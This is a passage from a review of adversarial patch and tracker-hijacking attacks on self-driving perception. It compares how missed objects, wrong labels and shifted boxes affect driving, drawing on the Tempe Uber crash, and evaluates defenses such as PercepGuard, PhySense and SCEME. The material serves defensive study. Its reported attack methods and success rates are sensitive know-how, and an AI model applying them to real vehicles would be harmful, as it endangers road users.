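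It is unclear whether the attack needs a monitor. The 2025 paper calls static, printed patches insufficient because the pattern has to change during the attack. But in the 2024 version, Ma and colleagues used printed patches 29 inches (74 cm) square and reported success in 77.5% of 40 clips. The rate was 85% on the roof of a parking structure and 70% inside, where the light was much dimmer. In that version, they mentioned the monitor only as an option for making the attack more robust.

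The later paper does not explain the change. One possible reason is that a printed patch works over only a short stretch of the approach, so its effect could start and stop as the distance changes, without anyone switching it. Neither version tests this. If that is the reason, a printed attack would depend on the victim passing through that stretch at a suitable speed, whereas a monitor lets the attacker control the timing.

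### Simulated collisions and emergency stops

Ma and colleagues measured how fast, how far and for how long the hijacked record moved in the physical tests of ControlLoc, and fed this movement into Apollo in the LGSVL driving simulator. In the physical tests themselves, the attack did not make any car brake or crash. The simulated scenes included other vehicles, pedestrians, rain and fog. Without an attack, Apollo had no collisions and made no unnecessary emergency stops.

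The paper gives two sets of results. Its abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of move-out runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3% of move-in runs, an average of 84.4%. The simulation section reports 72.1% and 82.9%, an average of 77.5%. The second set fits the experiment described in that section, where ten runs at each of seven speeds on two paths make 140 runs per goal. Success in 101 and 116 of those runs would give the reported rates. The abstract's rates fit 58 and 77 successes out of 80, the number of runs per goal in the 2024 version. They may come from an intermediate version of the experiment, so 82.9% is the safer figure for unnecessary stops.

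Move-out attacks worked better at higher speeds, because a slow car might not reach the obstacle before the false record expired. The 2024 version has the same pattern, with collisions in 65% of runs at 20 km/h and 77.5% at 40 km/h. But move-in attacks worked less well at high speeds, because the victim could pass the parked car before the false record had moved far enough into the victim's lane. On path 4, the average displacement from the physical tests was too small to cause a stop at 70 km/h.

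The simulation starts from the movement of an already hijacked record, so its rates do not include cases where the patch fails. If the two stages are independent, multiplying their success rates gives about 51% for a collision and 72% for an unnecessary stop. These estimates are rough because the tests took place at different speeds and distances.

The collision rate also depends on how long the real car stays missing after the attack. Its detections return immediately, but the tracker needs H frames to create a new record. Jia and colleagues used 0.2 seconds for H, and a vehicle at 40 km/h would travel 2.2 metres in that time. Ma and colleagues do not state the value of H in the simulation or say when they returned the real car to the planner. A shorter gap would give the victim more time to brake, so the 72% figure is hard to apply to another system. The result for unnecessary stops depends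 less on H, because the false record in the lane causes the stop and can last for R frames.

### Defenses against ControlLoc

Several existing defenses look for behaviour that does not fit an object's class. PercepGuard checks whether an object moves in a way that matches its label. ControlLoc evaded it 98.8% of the time, because the hijacked record is labeled a car and also moves like one. PhySense also checks an object's appearance and its interactions with other objects, and ControlLoc evaded it 89.16% of the time.

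The group also tried VOGUES, which compares the tracker's output with an estimate of the object's pose. With multi-object tracking, it raised false alarms in 95% of normal cases, so it was unusable as a defense. Its designers had evaluated it on attacks against single-object trackers. Ma and colleagues argue that two other consistency checks, VisionGuard and PhyScout, would also fail against smooth false movement, but did not test either.

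Five simple filters on the camera image gave little protection: JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, added noise, median blur and a filter that averages similar parts of the picture. Only median blur partly reduced the attack's success, but a blur strong enough to help also made the detector less accurate on ordinary images.

Other sensors help only if the system gives them enough weight. When Apollo combined several sensors but relied mainly on the camera, the attack still succeeded in 76.8% of simulated runs, almost the same rate as without the other sensors. When Apollo relied mainly on LiDAR, it could often correct the false position. Radar-based automatic emergency braking might prevent some collisions after a move-out attack, but it would not prevent an unnecessary stop after a move-in attack.

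The group suggests stricter rules for keeping records that no longer match a detection, such as rules that consider the tracker's confidence. These would target the period in which the false record drifts. They could also make a system drop its records of real cars that pass briefly behind other vehicles, but the group did not measure this effect.

They did not test any commercial driving system, and they acknowledge that attacks from the research literature generally have a limited effect on such systems. They also left two-stage detectors for future work.

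### Flooding trackers with small boxes

A more recent attack disrupts tracking without giving any object a chosen position. Despite its subtitle, "Attacks on Image Sensors", *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) does not interfere with a physical camera. It changes the pixels of frames from CARLA, a driving simulator, before they reach the detector. The attack increases

L = Σ σ(c_i) · σ(p_i) / Σ [ σ(w_i) · σ(h_i) ]²,

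where c_i and p_i are candidate i's confidence and class score, w_i and h_i are its width and height, and σ is the sigmoid function. This raises the scores and shrinks the boxes. Small boxes rarely overlap enough for NMS to remove them, so the detector reports many objects that are not there.

Wu and colleagues tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with the trackers SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT. They updated the perturbation once per frame for 300 frames on each of seven simulated maps, and limited its strength to 8, presumably out of 255 brightness levels. The attack had little effect in the first frames and became stronger as the updates accumulated.

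HOTA is a tracking score that combines how accurately a system detects objects with how consistently it follows them. For trackers paired with YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53.45–56.19% to 14.85–17.03%. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25.06–26.86%.

A second measure, MOTA, is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed objects, false objects and identity switches) to true objects. Its worst value was −772.60%, or about 8.7 errors for every true object. The group attributes the negative values to false objects. False objects lower both measures even when the tracker still follows every real car correctly, so the results do not show that the attack moved the tracker's record of a real car or gave it a false velocity.

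The group also computed one universal perturbation on a single map and applied it to all frames, but it was weaker than the version updated for each frame. Most of the false objects were birds with YOLOv3 and chairs with YOLOv4. Wu and colleagues point out that driving systems mainly track vehicles and would often filter these objects out. They suggest adding a target to the universal attack to make it more effective, but did not test this.

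## Whether a wrong label or box misleads driving more than a missed object

An error in a detector or a tracker matters on the road only if it changes what the car does. Several of the groups whose attacks appear above argue that a confident false entry does this more reliably than a missing one. Put together, their reasoning has four steps:

1. A tracker keeps its record of an object through short gaps, so a few missed frames have no effect.
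2. A stored map or a fallback state covers some of the longer gaps.
3. Where information is missing, the planner can slow down.
4. A confident wrong detection leaves no gap to notice, so the car acts on it.

The tracker's settings determine how long a gap it can bridge. Jia and colleagues mainly assumed a limit of 60 missed frames. Wang and colleagues give much shorter limits for two open-source driving systems: 6 frames for Baidu Apollo and 5 for Autoware.AI. At 20 frames per second, six frames last 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 35 mph travels less than 5 metres.

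Pavlitska and colleagues tested ATLAS, the traffic light recognition software on the Karlsruhe research vehicle, and found that hiding a light always produced the fallback state "unknown", which a planner can use as a signal to drive cautiously. ATLAS also discards implausible lights, so a false detection has to be plausible as well as confident to be kept.

The argument about caution works for objects that the system already expects, but much less well for road users it has never detected. A planner can be careful about a missing traffic light because a map or an earlier detection indicates that one should be there. It has no such reason to expect a particular pedestrian, so if the detector misses someone from the start, the planner receives the same input as it would on an empty road.

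### How a class becomes a predicted path

A planner needs predictions of where objects will be in a few seconds as well as their current positions. An object's class helps predict its movement, because vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians tend to move differently. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report on a fatal 2018 crash describes how one system used the class. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the system and was testing it on public roads.

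The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then combined a typical goal for that class with the object's earlier positions to predict several possible paths:

- A vehicle in a travel lane generally had the goal of following that lane, and a bicycle could have the same goal.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no set goal. The system could still predict a crossing from the person's speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.
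- An "other" object had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary.

Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions and started again.

The system ignored an "other" object unless it was directly on the car's path, where it could count as an obstacle even without a known class. For an object to one side, the class and the history determined whether the system predicted that it would move into the car's path. This was an experimental system, and others may use different rules. A planner may also use the class to decide who has right of way or how much room to leave when passing.

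### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running this system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. No attacker was involved. She was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk, and the car was in the right lane at about 45 mph. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The table is based on the NTSB timeline.

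| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
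| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The system got her path wrong in two ways. When it changed her class, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When the class stayed the same for a moment, it assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, both kinds of prediction placed her outside the car's path.

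The timing made these errors serious. The system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its build-up to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was about 46 metres away, so a correct prediction then could still have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds, it had about 21 metres left and would have needed about 27 even with full braking from that instant.

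Other decisions removed the remaining protection. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency. After that second, the system planned only a gradual slowdown, because it did not brake fully for a crash it could no longer avoid. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. The operator was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

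The crash shows that misclassifying an object can be as dangerous as missing it. It does not show that a wrong class is worse, because a car that had missed the woman completely would not have braked for her either. It also suggests that an attacker may not need a stable false label. Against a system with these rules, a pattern that made the class switch back and forth could keep erasing the object's history. The targeted success rate counts only the frames with the chosen label, so a low rate could understate that danger.

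Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version and reported that it would have classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This result comes from Uber's own simulation, and it doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped, because the newer version included other changes and also classified her correctly.

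### When hiding an object changes what the car does

In the stop-sign simulation described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that hiding attacks caused no violations, even those that often fooled the detector. They attributed this to the distances at which the attacks worked. A car at 30 mph needs around 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLOv3 still detected Zhao and colleagues' altered sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker therefore had a record of the sign before the car had to brake.

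Hiding the sign matters most between the distance at which the detector would normally start to find it and the shortest distance in which the car can stop. If the detector misses the sign only when the car is already within that stopping distance, the miss comes too late to have much effect. An attack can therefore have a high average success rate over the whole approach but fail at the distances that matter most.

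The usual training method also puts too little weight on distant signs. A sign of real size L at distance D has a size in the image of

s = fL/D,

where f is the camera's focal length. If the car moves at a constant speed v and the camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames in which the sign has a size close to s is proportional to

ηLf/(v·s²).

Small sizes are therefore much more common than large ones, but earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally. For example, a sign grows tenfold in the image as a car approaches from 40 to 4 metres, but it stays below twice its initial size for the first 20 metres, or 56% of the frames. Sampling all sizes equally would take only 11% of the training examples from that part of the approach.

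Wang and colleagues' method, SysAdv, samples each sign size s in proportion to 1/s² and uses only the distances at which hiding the sign could change whether the car stops. Wang and colleagues applied it to Eykholt and colleagues' stickers for YOLOv2, and to a newer attack, FTE, for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. They printed the new signs, filmed them from a range of distances and fed the measured detection rates into the simulator. The table shows how often the car crossed the stop line in ten runs at each speed. It leaves out cases in which the car also failed to stop for an ordinary sign.

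| Detector | Speed | Original attack | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average success rate changed much less, rising from 41.0% to 62.3% for YOLOv5. Between 20 and 25 metres, however, it rose from 11.8% to 93.4%, and a car at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop. At 25 mph, the car can start braking when it is closer, where this attack was weak. The 10% in the table required an extra smoothing term, without which the car never crossed the line.

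The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. When the car braked from 35 mph at 3.4 metres per second squared, there were violations in 20% of runs under the original FTE attack with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. At 6 metres per second squared, there were none. Stopping from 35 mph at the gentler rate takes about 36 metres, and YOLOv5 detected even an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres. Some of the violations might therefore have happened without an attack, but the comparison doesn't include an ordinary sign with gentle braking. Under SysAdv, the violation rate was at least 90% with both tracker settings at both braking rates.

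Hiding pedestrians had more effect, even before SysAdv was applied. With the original version of a patch for T-shirts, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. SysAdv raised this average to 82%. With YOLOv5 at 25 mph, the rate rose from 0% to 70%.

These results weaken the claim that tracking makes missed objects fairly harmless. But they come from a simulator that treats every frame as independent, with ten runs per setting and patches computed with full access to older detectors. The production cars described earlier also kept signs in memory after they disappeared, which would make a stop sign harder to hide than it was in this simulation. Long-term memory would help less with a pedestrian who moves.

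### A box that still overlaps the pedestrian

A patch may break a pedestrian's box into several pieces or shrink it to the upper body. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a car would still slow down or stop for these boxes, so the attack would not endanger the pedestrian. This is almost the opposite of the claim about shifted boxes. Standard measures still count the attack as successful if no remaining box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the original.

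They propose a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate. An image counts as successfully attacked only if it contains at least one person whom no predicted box overlaps at all. They train their patch to lower the product of objectness, class score and IoU, so that it suppresses well-placed boxes as well as confident ones.

The two measures can rank attacks differently. The group trained its patch and one from an earlier method, T-SEA, on YOLOv5 and tested both on seven other detectors with INRIA, a set of photographs of people. The new patch lowered mean average precision to 34.2, compared with 55.7 for T-SEA, but it completely hid at least one person in fewer images (21.7% against 28.4%). Much of the additional drop must therefore have come from boxes that still touched the person, or from extra boxes.

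This argument assumes that those boxes would keep a pedestrian safe, but the group does not support that with a planner test. The assumption is most convincing for someone directly in front of the car, where any obstacle is a reason to brake. The Tempe crash is a counterexample for someone about to enter the lane. Uber's system tracked the woman until the impact, but it predicted the wrong path for her because of the wrong classes and missing tracking history. Cao and colleagues' definition of success also does not depend on the class, so it treats a pedestrian labeled "vehicle" as safely detected.

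The effect of a moved box also depends on the object's size. If a box keeps its size but its IoU with the true box falls to 0.1, a person half a metre wide appears to have moved 0.4 metres, which may make little difference to braking. A car 1.8 metres wide appears to have moved almost 1.5 metres, and a planner might conclude that there is room to pass. A measure based on single images also cannot capture a false velocity in the tracker.

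### Seven errors compared

The table applies this evidence to seven errors. Driving or simulation tests support the rows on the red light, the two moved cars and the missed pedestrian. The Tempe crash supports the row on a pedestrian labeled "vehicle", and the other two rows are inferences.

| True object | Reported as | Likely action | Harm compared with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Person at the roadside | Drives past, perhaps more slowly | Similar |
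| Red light | Green light | Drives through the junction | Worse |
| Car | Bus | Drives much as before | Less |
| Pedestrian about to enter the lane | Vehicle | May expect movement along the road and not brake | Similar |
| Car ahead | Car outside the lane | May not brake in time | Similar, with fewer attacked frames |
| Parked car | Car moving into the lane | Brakes hard | Worse |
| Pedestrian in the lane | Nothing | Does not brake | This is the miss |

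The red light supports the claim most clearly. Hiding it left ATLAS with an unknown state, while a false green made the research vehicle keep its speed. A speed limit sign is similar if the car has no stored limit to compare it with. The car can keep the previous limit if the detector misses the sign, but a false number replaces that limit.

If a detector labels a stop sign "person", the car has no reason to stop at the line, just as if the detector had missed the sign, though it might slow down for a person at the roadside. Relabeling could take effect sooner than hiding. If the tracker matches objects by position and keeps only the latest class, "person" would replace "stop sign" immediately, whereas after a hiding attack the tracker would keep the sign until it had gone undetected for a set number of frames. The simulation of ShapeShifter did not test this.

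Mislabeling a car as a bus would probably change little for a vehicle behind it. Uber's system had a single class for vehicles, so the error would not have changed the predicted goal. Missing the car entirely would be much more dangerous. The mislabeling could matter more for a traffic camera used to give buses priority.

The effect of labeling a pedestrian as a vehicle depends on where the person is. Someone already in the car's lane is still an obstacle, so the car should brake. Someone at the edge of the lane may appear to be a vehicle that will stay in its own lane. Missing the person completely is worse in the first case and about equally bad in the second.

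Moving the box of the car ahead out of the lane has much the same effect as hiding the car, because the planner has no reason to brake for it. The attacks differ in how long they have to work, but only slightly with Apollo's settings, under which hiding takes six frames and a hijack about three. After a hijack, Apollo also needs only four detections to start a new record of the real car. Ma and colleagues nevertheless report collisions in about 72% of their simulated runs.

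Moving a parked car's box into the lane is worse than hiding the car, since a car parked at the roadside usually requires no response. The same group reports unnecessary emergency stops in more than 80% of runs. The main danger is that a vehicle behind cannot stop in time. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say that unnecessary braking caused these crashes, but they show that such collisions were common even without an attack.

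A wrong label or shifted box therefore doesn't always mislead driving more than a missed object. It does when the class determines what the car should do, as with a traffic light, or when the attack makes a harmless object appear to be an obstacle, but not when the planner only needs to know that something is in the way.

The overall risk also depends on how likely each attack is to succeed. In the tests with store products and the portable traffic light, printed patches removed the true label more easily than they produced a chosen one. An attacker may therefore find it easier to cause the less harmful error, except with a pedestrian in the road, where removing the true label is more dangerous than replacing it with a chosen one.

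### Lidar, maps, more cameras and end-to-end driving

One objection to the comparison is that many self-driving cars do not rely on a single camera. Lidar measures distance directly, so it can detect a pedestrian the camera missed or show that a car has not moved sideways. In the simulations of tracker hijacking, however, lidar helped only when Apollo relied mainly on it rather than the camera.

Lidar helps less with labels than with missed objects or shifted boxes. Uber's car used its forward camera to recognize signs and the state of traffic lights, which depend on colour, symbols and text. Combining lidar with cameras may reduce the total number of dangerous errors, but it makes relabeling, such as a red light detected as green, a relatively more important threat.

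More sensors do not guarantee that a car classifies a road user correctly either. Uber's car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the NTSB timeline lists radar or lidar as the source of every recorded class. Radar estimated the woman's speed when it first detected her. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the system treated her as a new object, did not carry over the radar's estimate, and could not determine her velocity.

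A separate emergency braking system may be a better safeguard because it does not have to rely on the main system's label or predicted path. Volvo's simulations suggested that the braking system Uber had disabled might have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organization, recreated the conditions on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Such a system protects people in front of the car from both missed detections and wrong labels, but it cannot correct a red light that the main system has misread as green.

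Similarly, a map can reveal that the detector has missed a traffic light, but it cannot by itself correct a green label on a red light because it does not contain the light's current colour. Maps are more useful for permanent information such as speed limits. If the map contains a limit of 35 mph, the software could reject the reading of 85 in McAfee's test, provided that it gives the map priority over the camera. Maps do not help with a pedestrian or a car ahead.

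Several cameras help most when the attack affects only one of them, as with a laser aimed at a single lens. A printed patch is visible to every camera facing it. ATLAS used two camera streams, yet the patch still caused the research vehicle to drive on at a red light. A second traffic light without a patch was more useful, because the additional information has to come from something the attack does not alter.

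The last objection is that an end-to-end driving model may have no class label to change and no tracker to hijack. Such a model uses a neural network to turn camera images into a path or driving commands, without necessarily producing a list of objects. It also avoids the error in Uber's software, which discarded an object's history when the object's class changed. Modular systems remain relevant, since Ma and colleagues name the robotaxi company Zoox as a production-grade example of combining detection with tracking.

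An end-to-end driving model that outputs no labels or boxes still depends on the camera image. Pavlitska and colleagues list steering-angle prediction among the camera tasks on which adversarial attacks have already succeeded. An attack on an end-to-end model would have to change the steering or braking directly, and the label and box attacks described above do not show how difficult that would be. Comparing a wrong label with a missed object is also much less meaningful for such a model, because both could appear only as an unsafe path. Without a list of objects, there may be no label or box to check against a map or another sensor when the car takes that path.

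## Detecting a wrong label or a misplaced box

Software can check the detector's labels and boxes before the vehicle acts on them, but many checks only look for missing objects. For example, when a lidar finds an obstacle, the software may look for a camera box in the same place and raise an alarm if there is none. This check can detect a car that the detector missed, but not a car labeled as a bus, because the box still exists. A shifted box may also pass if the software accepts a loose match.

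Detecting a wrong label or a misplaced box requires checking the content of each entry in the detector's output, such as whether the object moves, looks and fits into the scene as its label implies. This check usually cannot replace a search for missing objects, because they leave no entry to examine.

### Proofs and training against hiding

A certified defense comes with a proof that no patch within certain limits can defeat it on a given image. The best-known certified patch defenses for detectors protect against attacks that hide objects. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) uses a patch-resistant classifier to map where objects of any class seem to be, and raises an alarm if part of the map isn't covered by a box. If a car is labeled "bus", its box still covers the car, so DetectorGuard doesn't raise an alarm.

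*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) runs the detector on many partly masked copies of the image, some with the whole patch covered, and uses the objects detected in those copies. This can recover the car, but it is not guaranteed to remove the false bus. Neither defense certifies that every reported label and position is correct.

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) limits how far an attacker can move a box. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the median of each box coordinate across the copies. The limit holds for faint changes to the whole image, but not for a patch, which changes a small area strongly.

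Adversarial training offers no proof of robustness, but it may work against a wider range of attacks. *PBCAT*, presented at ICCV 2025, trains a detector on images that combine small computed patches with faint changes to the whole picture. Its main tests use patches and clothing textures meant to hide people. The training might also make labels more stable, but only a targeted relabeling test could show that.

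### Comparing the label with the movement

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which classifies each object a second time using only its track. A recurrent neural network takes the centre coordinates, height and width of the object's box in each frame. It processes the frames in order, keeping a running summary, and outputs a class. If that class differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. The image is not an input to the network, so a patch can influence it only by changing the boxes.

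Suppose a car follows another car 20 metres ahead, and a patch makes the detector label the car ahead a person. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high has a box of 90 by 75 pixels. A person 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall at the same distance would have a box of 25 by 85 pixels. The box labelled "person" is wider than it is tall and stays in the middle of the picture, so PercepGuard should classify the object as a car.

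An attacker who knows about the check can try to make the box narrow as well. Because the gap between the cars is constant, the box hardly moves, and its track then resembles that of a person standing in front of a stopped car. Man and colleagues therefore also gave the network the following car's speed and the object's relative speed. An object that stays 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second must also be moving at that speed, which is faster than any person can run.

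PercepGuard was trained separately on five classes from Berkeley Deep Drive and three classes from a driving simulator. It raised false alarms for 5% of objects in the real videos and 8% in the simulated ones. The digital attacks relabeled cars as persons, using patches 20 to 60 pixels wide in an image 416 pixels wide. PercepGuard caught more than 99% of the attacks that were not designed to evade it.

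Against attackers who knew the defense, it caught 98.7% of the relabelings with the smallest patch and 85.7% with the largest. The version with speeds caught 99.4% with the largest patch. Man and colleagues credit the speeds for this improvement, but the 85.7% comes from real videos with five classes and the 99.4% from simulated videos with three, so those differences may also have contributed. Detection fell to 85.3% when the attacker could also falsify the car's speed sensor, and to 72.7% when the lidar was compromised as well.

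On the road, the group displayed attacks on a 40-inch monitor behind a pickup truck or projected them from the following car. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45. It missed two attacks in which both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed. It caught every patch computed to evade it, but these patches were the smallest of the three sizes, which rarely evaded it in the digital tests either. The group estimates that the largest size would need a 120-inch display. Some of the road attacks just showed pictures of people or stop signs on the truck, which is closer to creating a fake object than to strictly relabeling a real one.

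A 5% false-alarm rate may be too high for a car that reacts strongly to every alarm. The Berkeley videos contain about 130,000 tracked objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, or roughly 80 objects per clip. If the 5% rate applied to all of them, PercepGuard would raise about four false alarms per clip. Man and colleagues recommend that the planner treat an alarm as a warning rather than ignore the object.

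They also found that five frames were enough to classify a track, which they describe as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But their videos had only five frames per second, so the five frames covered most of a second of movement. Five frames from a faster camera would show much less movement.

Interest in this method has since extended beyond cars. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) applies class-motion consistency to disguised uncrewed vessels.

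### A stop sign labeled as a standing person

Movement is much less useful when the real object is stationary and the false label names something that could be too. For example, a stop sign might stand 3 metres to the right of the path of a car with the same camera as before. As the car approaches from 30 to 20 metres away, the sign's box moves from 100 to 150 pixels right of the picture's centre and grows by half. The box of a person standing in the same place would move and grow in the same way. Adding the car's speed would confirm only that the object is stationary.

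The box's shape and height above the ground may still show that the object is a sign. The face of a sign 0.75 metres wide has a square box well above the ground, while a standing person has a tall, narrow box that reaches the ground. But if the false box extends down the pole to the ground, it might be 0.75 metres wide and 2.5 metres high, making its width 30% of its height, almost the same as for the person in the earlier example. PercepGuard's simulated data include traffic signs as a class, so it might learn some of the remaining differences between signs and people, but Man and colleagues did not test a stop sign relabeled as a person.

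Another check looks for a sudden change of label. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) uses a language model to reason about seven frames of driving data. In one case study, the detector correctly reports a stop sign for three frames and then calls it a speed limit sign. The model identifies the change as inconsistent, since signs do not normally turn into other signs. In a second case study, the box of a car ahead moves to the left lane, and in a third, a car ahead is labeled as a stop sign.

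This works only if the detector gets the label right at some point, which it almost never did in the drive-by video of ShapeShifter's "person" sign.

### Comparing the label with the scene

The surroundings may reveal a false label even when nothing moves. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, give the example of a speed limit sign at a pedestrian crossing, where a driver would expect a stop sign. Their system, SCEME, uses the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes and exchanges information between each region, the other regions and the whole scene. It then records a context profile for each region, which consists of the region's visual features and numbers that describe how the rest of the image changed those features.

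SCEME has a separate autoencoder for each class. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it, most accurately when the input is similar to its training data. If the detector labels a region "person", SCEME passes that region's profile through the "person" autoencoder. A large reconstruction error suggests that the label is wrong.

Li and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random attacked region has a larger error than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows their results for digital changes confined to the attacked area.

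| Attack | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | 0.938 | 0.959 |
| Hiding | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Creation | 0.869 | 0.886 |

SCEME can detect hiding attacks because Faster R-CNN nearly always proposes a region for the hidden object and then classifies it as background, and SCEME has a separate autoencoder for the background class. SCEME's AUC was between 0.968 and 0.989 for patterns designed as physical stickers, but these were pasted into the images rather than printed.

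An AUC doesn't show how many attacks a system would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate. For that, the group tested 1,000 stop signs that the detector had misclassified after an attack:

| False alarms per clean region | Caught by SCEME | Caught without the explicit context features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 33% |
| 1% | 74% | 64% |
| 10% | 93% | 91% |

Context helps most when false alarms have to be rare. Much of the performance comes from the region's own features, although these already contain some information about the surroundings. The false-alarm rates are per region, and an image can contain many regions, so the share of clean images with at least one alarm would be higher.

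The test cannot have included the group's own example, because COCO has no speed limit signs. The published results don't break down the 1,000 signs by false label. A person near a crossing is much less out of place than a speed limit sign, so the context may help less in detecting a false "person" label, though the region's own features could still show that the object is a sign.

SCEME is weak against an attacker who has full access to it. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) optimized its attacks against the detector and SCEME together. SCEME missed 91% of the successful relabelings on Pascal VOC and 84% on COCO, even at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

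Li and colleagues did not test shifted boxes. They excluded attacks on Faster R-CNN's first stage because they knew of none, although the 2018 attack targeted that stage's box corrections. According to Man and colleagues, SCEME cannot work with YOLO, which has no separate proposal stage.

### Combining size, texture and behavior

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, combine more kinds of evidence. Their system first estimates a three-dimensional box for each object, which gives its size in metres, and then examines:

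- **Size:** how common the object's dimensions are for each class.
- **Texture:** the surface pattern in eight small regions chosen at random within the box.
- **Behavior:** position, speed and acceleration over time, which indicate actions such as turning or changing lanes.
- **Interactions:** how other road users respond, such as a vehicle keeping its distance from the one ahead.

PhySense combines the evidence using a conditional random field, a model that finds the best overall set of labels for connected objects. It raises an alarm if its label for an object differs from the detector's, and it can suggest its own label as a correction. In the earlier example of the car labeled "person", the object's size and speed would both be wrong for a person, and other drivers would still treat it as a car.

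Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two real driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and a simulated one. They added patches based on three published attacks to make YOLOv3 misclassify objects. PhySense caught at least 99.6% of these misclassifications on every dataset and suggested the right class for at least 98%. It raised false alarms for about 5% of objects on nuScenes and in the simulation, and for none on KITTI. The paper also reports a false-negative rate above 5% on nuScenes, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate above 99%.

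Size was the most important cue. Without it, PhySense identified the correct class of only 70% of the attacked objects, compared with 83% to 89% without one of the other cues. Most of the remaining errors confused cars with trucks. Yu and colleagues consider these errors fairly harmless because a driving system would usually treat cars and trucks alike.

The group also recorded printed, displayed and projected attacks with the cameras of a Tesla Model 3. It analysed the recordings with its own software, so this did not test Tesla's detector. The results were close to those on the datasets, with a slight drop when other objects blocked the view. PhySense took about 0.04 seconds per input, a delay that barely changed the path of a simulated car.

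Yu and colleagues tried three strategies for attackers who knew the defense. Parts of PhySense provide no gradient, so these attacks used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines the best patterns found so far. When the attacks targeted texture and behavior, 12% of the patterns evaded PhySense at least once. Targeting its final output worked for 7%, and trying to exploit its memory of earlier frames never worked. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that more computing time could produce better attacks, so these figures are not upper limits.

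They also retested PercepGuard on their own attacks. It caught 95.9% of the relabelings but had a false-alarm rate of 23%, compared with 5% in its original evaluation, and often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. A motion check's false-alarm rate therefore seems to depend heavily on the data and training, so a carmaker could not assume it would match the published 5%.

As published, PhySense would not resolve the stop-sign example. Its five classes are bicycle, bus, pedestrian, car and truck, so it cannot give "stop sign" as the correct label.

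### When the label is right and the box is wrong

A shifted box that keeps the label "car" can still move like a car, and ControlLoc usually evaded both PercepGuard and PhySense. Man and colleagues had thought PercepGuard might detect tracker hijacking, partly because a fixed patch could hardly produce consistent false movement.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that uses a fixed camouflage pattern whose effect changes with the viewing angle. As the angle changes, the detector's three-dimensional box shifts smoothly from frame to frame, and the driving software brakes unnecessarily. The evaluation used public datasets and a limited set of models and driving systems, so it does not establish how often the attack would work on a road. The paper lists sensor fusion and checks of temporal and physical consistency as possible defenses, but concludes that they reduce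 the vulnerability without eliminating it.

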